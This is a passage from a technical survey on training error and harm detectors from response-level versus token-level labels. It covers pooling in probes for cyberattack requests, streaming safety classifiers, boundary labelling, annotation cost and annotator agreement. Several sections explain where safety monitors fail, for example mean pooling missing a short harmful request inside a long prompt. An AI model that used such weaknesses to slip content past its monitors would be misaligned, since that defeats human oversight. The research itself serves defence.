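The choice matters much more when the text is longer than anything in the training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their labels apply to users' prompts rather than responses, but the pooling problem is the same. Except where noted below, they trained on short prompts and tested on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which ordinary code might surround a harmful request.

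One of their new designs, MultiMax, replaces the attention-weighted average with a maximum. It has several learned vectors $v_h$ and adds up the highest score for each:

$$\text{score} = \sum_h \max_i\; v_h^\top x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation vector of token $i$ after it has passed through a small neural network. Another design computes an attention-weighted average within each window of $m = 10$ tokens and takes the highest:

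$$\text{score} = \max_t\; \frac{\sum_{i=t-m+1}^{t} a_i\, v^\top x_i}{\sum_{i=t-m+1}^{t} a_i}$$

The researchers' results on long prompts include two pairs of probes. Within each pair, the probes have the same training but use different pooling at test time, so comparing them isolates the effect of the pooling rule.

| Probe | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
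| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Trained with the mean, tested with the highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, tested with MultiMax | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Trained and tested with MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest attention-weighted window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averages miss so much because a short harmful request gets little weight in a long prompt. Suppose the request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt. The mean gives the request about 0.01% of the weight. Even if attention gives each of its tokens 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request gets only 1.6%. The maximum is instead prone to false alarms in long prompts, because every extra token is another chance of one. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, about 59% of harmless prompts of that length would trigger the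 probe.

Windows reduce both problems, since distant tokens cannot dilute a harmful passage and one stray token has to outweigh its neighbours. Kramár and colleagues measured a weighted error over all their test sets, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. The error was 2.6% for the windowed probe, 3.5% for attention, 5.4% for MultiMax and 6.2% for the mean. An attention probe trained on long prompts reached 2.4% but cost 22 times as much to train. So a suitable pooling rule can replace much of the long-prompt training data, at least in this domain.

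### Scoring a response before it ends

A detector that monitors a response as the model writes it needs a score at every token, so that it can stop the response partway. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained such a detector at Anthropic from labels on complete outputs. They fine-tuned a language model to predict at each token whether the whole output would be harmful. With $p_t$ for the prediction at token $t$ and $y$ for the label, the loss is

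$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(p_t, y)$$

The first term is the standard loss for predicting the next token, which the researchers include as regularization, with strength $\lambda$. They considered two definitions of $p_t$, a separate prediction for each token and the highest prediction so far:

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_t = \max_{s \le t}\, \sigma(z_s)$$

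The cumulative maximum turns the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. This matches how the detector is used, because a later low score cannot undo a decision to stop. The cumulative maximum also penalizes false alarms heavily in training. If token 3 of a harmless 100-token response gets the highest score, that score enters the loss 98 times.

Sharma and colleagues found that the cumulative maximum improved performance but could make training unstable, because the correction goes only to the highest-scoring token. They therefore blended the two definitions:

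$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Training therefore corrects each token separately at first and relies on the maximum later, when the scores are more informative.

Both definitions still compare the opening of a harmful response with a label of 1, even if nothing harmful has appeared yet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic paper, describes the problem with two exchanges that share a harmless opening, only one of which turns harmful. Ordinary cross-entropy on every token pushes the score towards 0.5 throughout the opening. That would be a good forecast of whether the exchange will turn harmful, but it is too high as a score for the text so far, which is harmless.

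Their solution is a linear probe on Claude's activations with two changes to its training. The labels still apply to a whole exchange, meaning the user's input and the model's response. The first change is to average the logits over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

They also weight the loss at each position by a softmax over these averages, with temperature $\tau = 1$:

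$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\; \ell\big(\sigma(\bar z_t),\, y\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Softmax pooling applies these weights to the scores, whereas here they apply to the losses. Without the averaging, the weights for "Born in 2002" would be those in the table for $\phi = 1$. The loss would be 0.20 with a label of 1 and 2.20 with a label of 0, which is close to the maximum, but "02" would still get a small share of the correction. Early in training, all scores are similar, so the weights are nearly equal and the loss is close to an ordinary average over tokens. As the scores spread out, the loss moves towards the maximum, without a schedule like the one for $\omega$.

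Once a later passage scores high, a harmless opening with low scores gets almost no weight, so the probe incurs little penalty for scoring it as harmless. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight.

Cunningham and colleagues tested these changes separately and together on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to obtain harmful information. They set every probe to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Either change alone reduced the number of harmful answers the probe let through, and both together reduced it the most. The combination also beat the cumulative maximum and the blended version. The best probe nearly matched a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, so exchange-level labels can train a strong detector that scores every token.

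The window length affects which faults such a detector can find. Performance peaked at around 16 tokens, which suits harmful instructions that continue for a sentence or more but can hide a much shorter error, such as a wrong year. If the token "02" in the year had a logit of 8 and the 15 tokens before it had logits of −2, the average would be about −1.4, and a detector with a threshold of 0 would miss the error.

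### Why the highlighted token may not be the error

The detector in the example classifies "Born in 2002" correctly when it uses the maximum token score, but it highlights "20" instead of "02". Swapping the scores of "20" and "02" would leave the mean, the maximum and the softmax-pooled score unchanged, so the label on this reply cannot correct the mistake. Only other examples can, such as a correct reply that contains "20". A detector could therefore have a response-level AUC of 1 while highlighting the wrong token in every response.

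This is a realistic risk because language models carry information from earlier tokens forward to later ones. In Niu and colleagues' comparison, a detector that used only the last token performed nearly as well as one that selected its tokens, even though the last token need not be the error. In the longer answer about CC, a detector might find the same information at the full stop after "Texas". The penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens makes the location even less precise, and Niu and colleagues note that the tokens their method selects may lie near the exact answer instead of on it.

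A detector can also learn to respond to words that often accompany a fault. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed the word "emergency". *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in its baseline probes, which misclassified discussions of in-game strategy as real harmful intent.

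With attention pooling, each token has both a score and an attention weight, and it isn't obvious which a heatmap should display. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" had a high score, but the attention weights were highest for "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the message as low-stakes. A heatmap of scores alone would highlight "jammer", which did little to determine the result.

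Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reduce the ambiguity by adding information about location. They first train a classifier on bags, then give the highest-scoring tokens their own positive labels and train a second classifier on individual tokens. In a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" can receive a positive label, because the earlier words do not yet make a claim. Their probe performed about equally well on the last token and on the whole statement, while probes trained only on last tokens got worse when they scored every token. But the researchers supplied part of the location information themselves, and this test still measures how well probes classify whole statements.

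They also shifted the language model's activations in the direction their probe had learned for true statements. This changed the probability of the correct ending differently from that of a random ending, which suggests that the direction is specifically related to truth. The result doesn't establish that the highest-scoring token in a false statement is the wrong one, and testing that requires labels on parts of responses. Such labels can also narrow the choice of token during training. For example, the loss from Obeso and colleagues takes the maximum only within an annotated span.

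### Finding where a response becomes unsafe

Alibaba's Qwen team converts each response-level label into an estimated location before training. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the procedure for a detector that monitors responses as a model writes them. For each token in a response labelled unsafe, several language models continue the text from that point. A classifier of whole responses then judges the completed versions. Let $u_i$ be the share of continuations from token $i$ that it considers unsafe or controversial. A larger language model also judges the text up to token $i$ on its own, with $J_i = 1$ if it is already unsafe. The boundary is the first token that meets both conditions:

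$$b = \min\{\, i : u_i \ge 0.85 \ \text{ and } \ J_i = 1 \,\}$$

Tokens before $b$ count as safe, while $b$ and all later tokens get the response's original label. The team chose the 85% threshold because it agreed well with human judgments in pilot experiments.

The second condition is needed because continuations measure how likely a text is to become harmful. If a user asks for something dangerous and the response begins "Sure, here are the steps", most continuations may be harmful even though the response contains nothing dangerous yet, so continuations alone would place the boundary too early. The larger model corrects this by evaluating only the text written so far, which adds a fine-grained judgment to the response label.

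The rule also treats everything after the boundary as unsafe, including any harmless paragraphs. This is acceptable if the detector only has to decide when to stop a response, but its scores cannot show where the unsafe part ends.

On English responses, the 8-billion-parameter streaming detector had an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for a version that reads the complete response before classifying it. The two versions also differ in architecture and in how much text they receive, so this gap doesn't measure the quality of the boundary labels.

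The Qwen team tested how well its detector locates unsafe content by having human annotators mark the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 responses. The detector's first flag fell in that sentence in almost 86% of them. The team had removed responses on which annotators disagreed, so the figure may be lower for less clear-cut cases. The detector did worse on 569 examples that included the model's reasoning as well as its answer, finding the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

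## What each kind of label costs to collect

Deriving token or step scores from response-level labels is most useful if fine-grained labels are expensive, as DeepSeek's researchers assumed. The few studies that timed annotators only partly support that assumption. Annotators have to read a response before judging it at all, so the extra time needed to mark faults depends on how much reading and thought the overall judgment already required.

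### Highlighting the reasons for a judgment

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) gives an early measurement of the time that highlighting adds to labelling. Two paid students and two of the authors each labelled 50 film reviews as positive or negative, and another 50 while also highlighting phrases that supported their decision. The table gives their times in seconds per kilobyte of text (roughly 1,000 characters).

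| Annotator | Label only | Label and highlights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 15 | 24 | 1.6 |
| Student 2 | 7 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Author 1 | 9 | 17 | 1.9 |
| Author 2 | 25 | 61 | 2.4 |

Highlighting roughly doubled the time for most annotators. The second student's ratio is much higher mainly because that student worked quickly without highlighting, perhaps by skimming. The annotators marked between 5 and 11 phrases per review on average, and each phrase added roughly 5 to 10 seconds.

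To train a classifier on the highlights, Zaidan and colleagues made copies of each review with one highlighted phrase deleted. If an annotator highlighted "don't go see this movie", the classifier should be less sure that the review is negative once that phrase is gone. Let $x_i$ be a vector that records which words review $i$ contains, $v_{ij}$ the vector for the copy without phrase $j$, and $y_i$ the label, which is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Training looks for weights $w$ that satisfy

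$$y_i\,(w^\top x_i - w^\top v_{ij}) \ge \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the required difference in confidence. The method allows violations at a penalty.

With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. A fairer comparison takes the annotators' time into account. If a label costs one unit and a label with highlights costs two, the results are:

| Reviews labelled | Reviews with highlights | Cost in units | Accuracy |
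|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 89.2% |
| 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 | 88.5% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 91.7% |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 92.2% |

For 1,600 units of annotation time, highlighting 800 reviews gave slightly better results than collecting twice as many plain labels. Highlighting only half of the 800 did almost as well and took a quarter less time. But the test set had only 200 reviews, so these gaps amount to one or two reviews. At the second student's pace, the fastest option would also take 2,200 units. The classifier was not pretrained, whereas a modern language model already associates "tedious" with criticism, so highlights may help it less.

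### Marking spans while comparing answers

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller increase in annotation time for long answers. Their annotators read a difficult question, a source document and two answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They highlighted spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. This took an average of 455 seconds per pair, 9% more than the 419 seconds for choosing alone.

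Annotators made about ten highlights per pair and ticked about four reasons for each, but took only 36 seconds longer. That is under four additional seconds per highlight, so highlighting probably replaced some of the work of comparing. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that choosing between two long answers already requires annotators to read both carefully and work out their reasons.

The researchers used the highlights to create new preference pairs. They gave Llama an answer with the annotator's feedback and told it to fix one disliked span at a time, from left to right. An answer with five disliked spans produces a chain of six versions, $a^0$ to $a^5$. Each revision counts as better than the version before it, which gives five pairs. In total, 277 answers yielded 1,303 pairs. The researchers then trained Llama on these pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

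Four people judged the resulting models in 263 comparisons on 40 prompts. The researchers converted these judgments into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. A model with rating $R_i$ should beat one with rating $R_j$ with probability

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

| Training pairs | Human Elo | Expected wins against plain comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 1383 | 38% |
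| Plain comparison of two answers | 1465 | 50% |
| Original answer and first edit | 1525 | 59% |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 1612 | 70% |
| Stepwise edits, random 277 pairs | 1620 | 71% |
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 73% |

For 9% more annotation time, the gain over plain comparison was large but uncertain, at 169 points (1634 against 1465) with a 95% interval of 4 to 247. When scored by an automatic judge on 138 prompts, the gap was larger, at 253 points (1629 against 1376).

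The random sample of 277 stepwise pairs controlled for the amount of training data, since the other methods also used 277 pairs. It did nearly as well as the full set, so the number of pairs explains little of the advantage. Because extra pairs add little, the researchers' argument that their protocol is over nine times as fast per training pair also carries less weight. The control doesn't test their suggestion that marking a single span per answer might be enough, because Llama had rewritten the answers using all the annotators' highlights before the researchers drew the sample.

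The results also depend on Llama, because the annotators' highlights affected training only through its rewrites. The researchers didn't test what happens if Llama revises its answers without highlights, so some of the improvement may come from revision itself. Every model trained on edits had also first learned to imitate the final rewrites, while the model trained on plain comparisons had not. That first stage brought no improvement on its own (1377 against 1383 for the original Llama), but it could have made the later training more effective. The study is good evidence that spans are cheap to collect alongside a comparison, but weaker evidence that they caused the gain.

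### One answer marked or four compared

Wu and colleagues paid annotators about $1.65 per question, whether they marked errors or compared answers. Each task took about six minutes, and the researchers concluded that fine-grained feedback costs no more to collect than preferences.

The two tasks covered different amounts of text, however. Workers marked errors in one answer at a time but compared four answers at once, which gives six pairs. Marking therefore took 6 minutes per answer, and comparing took 1.5 minutes. Preferences would be much cheaper for a developer who wants labels on as many answers as possible.

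The marking task, however, also required workers to mark the sentences in the source passages that contained information missing from the answer, and to rewrite the answer to correct every error. Marking errors alone would have taken less than six minutes. Because both tasks required reading the question and the passages, comparing two answers would probably have taken more than half as long as comparing four. The equal cost per question therefore depends on this particular design.

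Fine-grained labels also require work before annotation begins. Wu and colleagues point out that defining suitable error types and units for each task takes considerable manual effort. Simpler definitions make annotation faster. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a study of machine translation, annotators marked only each error's location and severity. They worked 32% faster than annotators who also had to classify each error, and they didn't need training in the categories.

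### Checkable answers and expert proofs

Response-level labels save the most time over token-level labels when a program can check the result. Once a mathematics problem has a reference answer, a program can label another solution right or wrong in a fraction of a second, but a person has to read the solution to mark its first wrong step.

The problems and their reference answers still cost money. *EternalMath* (2026) notes that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, needed nearly 1,000 expert contributors and a $500,000 prize pool. But a developer can reuse each question. If a question costs $100 to write and a model attempts it 1,000 times, each outcome label costs 10 cents. *EternalMath* reduces the initial cost by using language models to turn published theorems into questions whose answers a program can compute.

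Natural-language proofs are different because they have no final answer that settles whether they are valid. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), mathematically trained annotators judged every step of solutions to hard competition problems. The first round of labelling and three rounds of review took over 500 hours. The dataset contains 200 proofs, according to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), so each proof took about 2.5 hours on average.

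Response-level labels also take a lot of time here. For *ProofVerifier* (2026), people spent about 90 hours checking 864 proofs, or about six minutes per proof. That is far less than the 2.5 hours for *Hard2Verify*, but the difference doesn't measure how much time step labels add. The 864 proofs covered only 18 problems, so the checkers could become familiar with each one, and the 2.5 hours includes repeated reviews. Marking the first mistake should add little time, because rejecting a proof already requires finding a mistake, but judging all the later steps adds much more.

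When each label takes this long, it helps to choose which solutions to label, as Lightman and colleagues did with active learning. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) note in *LEMON* that probes are tied to the model they were trained on, so each new model usually needs new labels.

### How models write token labels

Developers now often use language models instead of people to write the labels. In *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026), a study of opinions in text, several models marked spans in each sentence and another model pass resolved their disagreements. This cost 1.7 to 3.6 cents per sentence, compared with about 55 cents for one pass by a human crowdworker.

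*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes such a process in detail for mathematics. Its method, TokenHD, starts with solutions written by GPT-4o-mini and produces token-level labels as follows:

1. Four other models, called critics, each read a solution and copy out every fragment that contains an error. Each critic does this several times, because its answers vary.
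2. A program looks for the copied fragments in the solution. Only 64% match exactly on average, often because a critic has changed the formatting of a formula. One of the critics, o4-mini, then finds the original wording in up to three attempts, which raises the share to 98%.
3. Every token that overlaps a fragment gets a 1, and every other token gets a 0.
4. The method averages these values over each critic's attempts, then takes a weighted average over the critics.

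If $a_i^{k,c}$ is the value that critic $k$ gives token $i$ in attempt $c$, the final label is

$$\bar a_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} a_i^{k,c}$$

where $C$ is the number of attempts and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The researchers chose the weights that best reproduced labels from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, on a small set of solutions. These models were too expensive to label all the training data.

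Suppose three critics check the answer about CC four times each, and the table shows how often they mark "02".

| Critic | Weight | Attempts that mark "02" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.6 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Weak | 0.1 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The weighted label is 0.60, while a plain average would be 0.42. The difference matters because TokenHD discards a solution if no token in it reaches 0.5. It also discards solutions with a wrong final answer but no marked error, so a response-level label that is easy to collect catches some mistakes that all the critics missed. About 49,000 solutions remained for training.

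### How good the labels and the detector are

On incorrect solutions, the plain average of the four critics had a token-level F1 of 60.2 against reference labels from GPT-5 and o3, while the weighted average had 78.2. Because the researchers had fitted the weights to labels from the same two models, the higher score shows agreement with those models more than accuracy.

Human raters checked a sample of labels and gave them 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code. These ratings are limited evidence of label quality because they cover the reference labels used for testing, not the critics' labels used for training, and because the raters had help from another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The raters also judged existing marks instead of marking the solutions themselves, which makes missing marks easier to overlook.

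The researchers trained small Qwen models on the critics' labels. On incorrect solutions to MATH problems, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 64.6. It beat three of the four critics that labelled its training data, including QwQ-32B (55.1), but not o4-mini (71.4). Even the 0.6-billion-parameter version reached 63.6. The detectors also need much less compute than the critics, because they score tokens without writing out reasoning. Performance mostly levelled off after half the training data, so the researchers could have collected fewer labels with little loss in performance.

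TokenHD also beat a 72-billion-parameter process reward model by at least 30 points on every test. The comparison favours TokenHD because the researchers gave every token in a step that step's score. Even a process reward model that found exactly the right step would lose precision for the correct words around the error.

In a test of self-correction, marking the faulty paragraph gave most of the benefit of marking the faulty tokens. GPT-4o-mini had up to three attempts to fix its incorrect solutions. It succeeded in 16.9% of cases when told only that the answer was wrong, 19.1% when TokenHD's scores marked the faulty paragraph, and 19.9% when they marked the tokens.

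### Typical errors in model-written spans

Some labeling errors are mechanical. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao of Apple (*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, 2026) asked four models to mark translation errors by quoting the text and giving its character positions. For every model, at least 80% of the positions didn't match the quoted text. They therefore ignored the positions and searched for each quotation, taking the first match. This usually works for long quotations but can fail for short ones. In the answer about CC, a mark meant for "cat" in the last sentence would be placed on "cat" in the first.

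The models also make errors in what they detect. The next table uses F1 scores to compare how well human annotators matched one another with how well the models matched the humans on English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations.

| Type of span | Between humans | Between models and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
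| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0 |

The best models come close to human annotators on serious and common errors, but all of them do much worse on minor and rare ones. A detector trained on their labels would learn to treat many minor errors as correct text. The researchers used four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, and turned reasoning off for two of them, so the strongest current models may do better.

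Instructions also affect the labels. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found that removing the detailed guidelines cut Llama 3.3's F1 from 0.20 to 0.11 on texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts. Asking the same model to reason first reduced the number of errors it marked from 2.4 to 0.8 per text, because it tended to dismiss possible errors as it reasoned. Across three tasks, the models they tested made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost much less.

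Annotators can correct a model's marks instead of starting from nothing, but how much time this saves depends on whether it is measured per error span or in total. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) cut annotators' time from 71 to 31 seconds per error span by marking likely errors in advance. Part of this reduction came from annotators recording more spans with assistance, 1.6 per segment instead of 0.5, according to Almaghout and colleagues. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), annotators revised a complete set of automatic marks but still had to read the whole translation, and total time fell by only 12% for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German.

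## How well annotators agree on responses, sentences and spans

Span labels are worth their extra cost only if a second annotator would mark mostly the same text. In Apple's translation study, human annotators often marked different text. They may have disagreed about whether there was an error at all, or only about where it started and ended, and the difference matters for training.

### Kappa and overlap

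The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can look high when faults are rare. Suppose two annotators each reject 10 of 100 answers, and 5 of the rejected answers are the same. They agree on 90 answers, but if each had picked 10 answers at random, they would still agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

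Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the example, kappa is $(0.90-0.82)/(1-0.82) \approx 0.44$, which indicates much weaker agreement than the raw figure of 90% does.

Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for more than two annotators. The agreement on one item is the share of pairs of annotators who chose the same label. If $n$ people judge an item and $n_j$ of them choose label $j$, it is

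$$P = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)$$

An item scores 1 if its three votes are identical and 1/3 if they split two to one. $p_o$ is the average score over all items, and $p_e$ is the sum of the squared shares of each label in the whole dataset.

Kappa needs a fixed list of items, which free highlighting doesn't provide. Researchers therefore often measure how much two sets of marked characters, $A$ and $B$, overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is

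$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose one annotator marks "born in 2002" in the answer about CC and another marks only "2002". They have found the same error, but their spans share only 4 of 12 characters, so their IoU is 0.33 and their character-level F1 is 0.50. Unlike kappa, IoU does not correct for chance, so a score of 0.45 on each does not indicate the same level of agreement.

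### Agreement at different units

Wu and colleagues had two people annotate each of 300 answers in their question-answering study. The annotators agreed much more often about larger units than about exact span boundaries.

| Judgment | Unit | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Sub-sentence | 83% | 0.66 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable | Sentence | 92% | 0.82 |
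| Information missing | Whole answer | 85% | 0.60 |

The study gives only the percentages, so the kappas are rough estimates. They assume that both annotators found faults as often as faults appear in the study's feedback data, which is in 48% of sub-sentences, 32% of sentences and 75% of answers. The estimate for sentences is probably a little high, because the 32% leaves out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance.

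Annotators did not always agree more on larger units. The judgment about the whole answer has the lowest estimated kappa, but it is also a different kind of judgment, since annotators have to compare the answer with everything in the source passages. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed less about which of two answers was better than about any of these specific faults, and attributed this to the faults' more concrete definitions. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, by contrast, annotators reached a kappa of 0.47 on preferences but had negligible agreement on spans.

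*RAGTruth* (2024) is a set of nearly 18,000 responses that language models wrote using source texts. Annotators saw the source text next to six models' responses, highlighted unsupported passages and sorted them into four types. Two people labelled each response independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed significantly. The two agreed in 91.8% of cases at the response level and 78.8% at the span level, according to Cobus Greyling's summary of the dataset. Neither percentage is corrected for chance agreement. About 29% of the question-answering responses contain a hallucination. If the rate were the same across the whole dataset, 91.8% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.80.

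A more recent dataset allows a closer comparison because the same people judged the same items at both levels. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, collected 20,000 answers to questions about images, some from AI models and some from people who inserted errors on purpose. Three annotators marked the errors in each answer. The researchers measured agreement on whether an answer contained any error, using a relative of kappa that assumes chance agreement of 50%. The score was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers and 0.57 for answers written by people, so pairs of annotators agreed on about 70% and 79% of answers, respectively.

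For model answers that another model had preselected as likely to contain errors, agreement on whether errors were present was 0.46, and the average IoU of the spans was 0.42. The IoU fell to 0.31 when a match also required the same error type. The guidelines told annotators to mark only the fewest characters that would have to change, but a clear rule doesn't guarantee narrow spans. In one example, a model stated that a black sheep was grazing. All three annotators found an error of the same type, but one marked four short stretches of the answer, another marked two longer ones, and the third marked the whole answer. Their pairwise IoU ranged from 0.54 to 0.66.

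### Whole-response judgments also vary

Response-level labels are not always reliable either. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether answers to general-knowledge questions contained a factual error. The annotators had a short reference answer and could look up anything it did not settle. Cohen's kappa was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88) on 300 answers that two people labelled independently.

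By contrast, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 for TRIVIA+, a dataset whose annotators checked answers against articles averaging 9,300 characters and running up to 94,000. The annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, and the strictest sentence label determined the response's label. The 0.46 may therefore reflect agreement on sentences more than on responses. The researchers suspect that the long articles made the task particularly hard. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time.

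The two kappas come from different people, questions and guidelines, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of length. But an annotator can easily miss one unsupported detail in a long article, whether the final label applies to the response, a sentence or a span.

### Mu-SHROOM and its soft labels

Mu-SHROOM was a 2025 competition to find hallucinated spans in answers written in 14 languages. Its organizers published each annotator's marks as well as a final version. The English test set has 1,665 sets of marks for 154 answers, or about 11 per answer.

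The organizers combined the marks in two ways. A soft label gives each piece of text the share of annotators who marked it. A hard label includes only text that more than half of them marked. Suppose ten people annotate the answer about CC. All ten mark "2002", and four also mark "born in". The soft label is 1.0 for "2002" and 0.4 for "born in", while the hard label covers only "2002". If two more people had marked "born in", the hard label would cover the whole phrase, but the soft label for "born in" would rise only to 0.6.

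The competition scored hard-label predictions by IoU and soft-label predictions by Spearman correlation, which measures how closely a detector's ranking of pieces of text matches the annotators' ranking.

Huang, He and colleagues (2025), one of the competing teams, labelled the English validation set themselves and compared their marks with the official ones in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*. Their average IoU was 0.43, with individual members ranging from 0.37 to 0.48. Their best automatic system reached 0.57 on the same data. They suggest that their own scores were low because they didn't have the exact reference texts and may have followed different guidelines.

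A comparison among the official annotators supports this explanation. In *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers evaluate hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compared each annotator's marks on the English test set with the majority of the others. The average IoU was 0.56, higher than the team's 0.43, although the two figures come from different answers. Still, the annotators' marks were far from identical, even though they worked on the same task for the same organizers.

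### One prediction, many scores

Disagreement about boundaries also affects how well a detector appears to work. Suppose a detector marks "2002" and the official annotation is "born in 2002". Its score depends on the measure:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| F1 for exactly matching spans | 0 |
| IoU of characters | 0.33 |
| F1 of characters | 0.50 |
| F1 of sentences | 1 |

Belikova and Rykov illustrate the same effect by comparing one prediction with character, word, entity and sentence annotations. The score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00 when each comparison uses the usual measure for that kind of annotation. All four count as "span-level" results, so two papers could report very different figures for equally good detectors.

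Real detectors show a similar gap. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to mark unsupported text in responses from six datasets. The model's overall F1 was 0.50 when they scored each token and 0.69 when they converted the same marks to sentences.

Belikova and Rykov propose a further measure, Span Coverage F1, for cases where the annotated region may be wider than the error. Let $P$ be the set of predicted spans and $G$ the set of annotated ones. Precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside an annotated span, and recall is the share of annotated spans that contain at least one predicted span:

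$$P_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|\{p \in P : p \subseteq g \text{ for some } g \in G\}|}{|P|}, \qquad R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|\{g \in G : p \subseteq g \text{ for some } p \in P\}|}{|G|}$$

The final score is their harmonic mean. In the example, "2002" would score 1. If the detector marked "born in 2002" and the annotator marked only "2002", the score would be 0.

The researchers tested the measure by treating each Mu-SHROOM annotator's marks as a detector's prediction. They compared these marks first with the text most of the other annotators had marked, then with all the text any of them had marked.

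| Measure | Against the majority | Against any annotator's marks |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for exactly matching spans | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| IoU of characters | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| F1 of characters | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The wider reference lowers the first three scores and raises the last, although the marks being scored are the same. A detector can also get a perfect Span Coverage F1 by marking a single character inside each annotated span. In the researchers' test, these characters made up only 3% of the annotated text. The researchers therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with a measure of overlap.

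### Boundaries, omissions and real differences

A low IoU does not show why two annotators differ. The pair who marked "born in 2002" and "2002" have an IoU of 0.33. If another pair both mark "born in 2002", but one also marks "in College Station, Texas" as false, their IoU is 12/37, or 0.32. The scores are almost the same, but only the first pair agree completely about the facts.

The clearest disagreements about boundaries are those where one annotator's marks lie inside the other's. Belikova and Rykov looked at 6,280 pairs of Mu-SHROOM annotations in which both annotators had marked something but their marks differed. In 22% of the pairs, one annotator's marks lay inside the other's and both had marked the same number of separate stretches. This is a lower limit for disagreement about boundaries, because pairs that overlapped only in part may also reflect it, but many of the remaining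 pairs could differ for other reasons.

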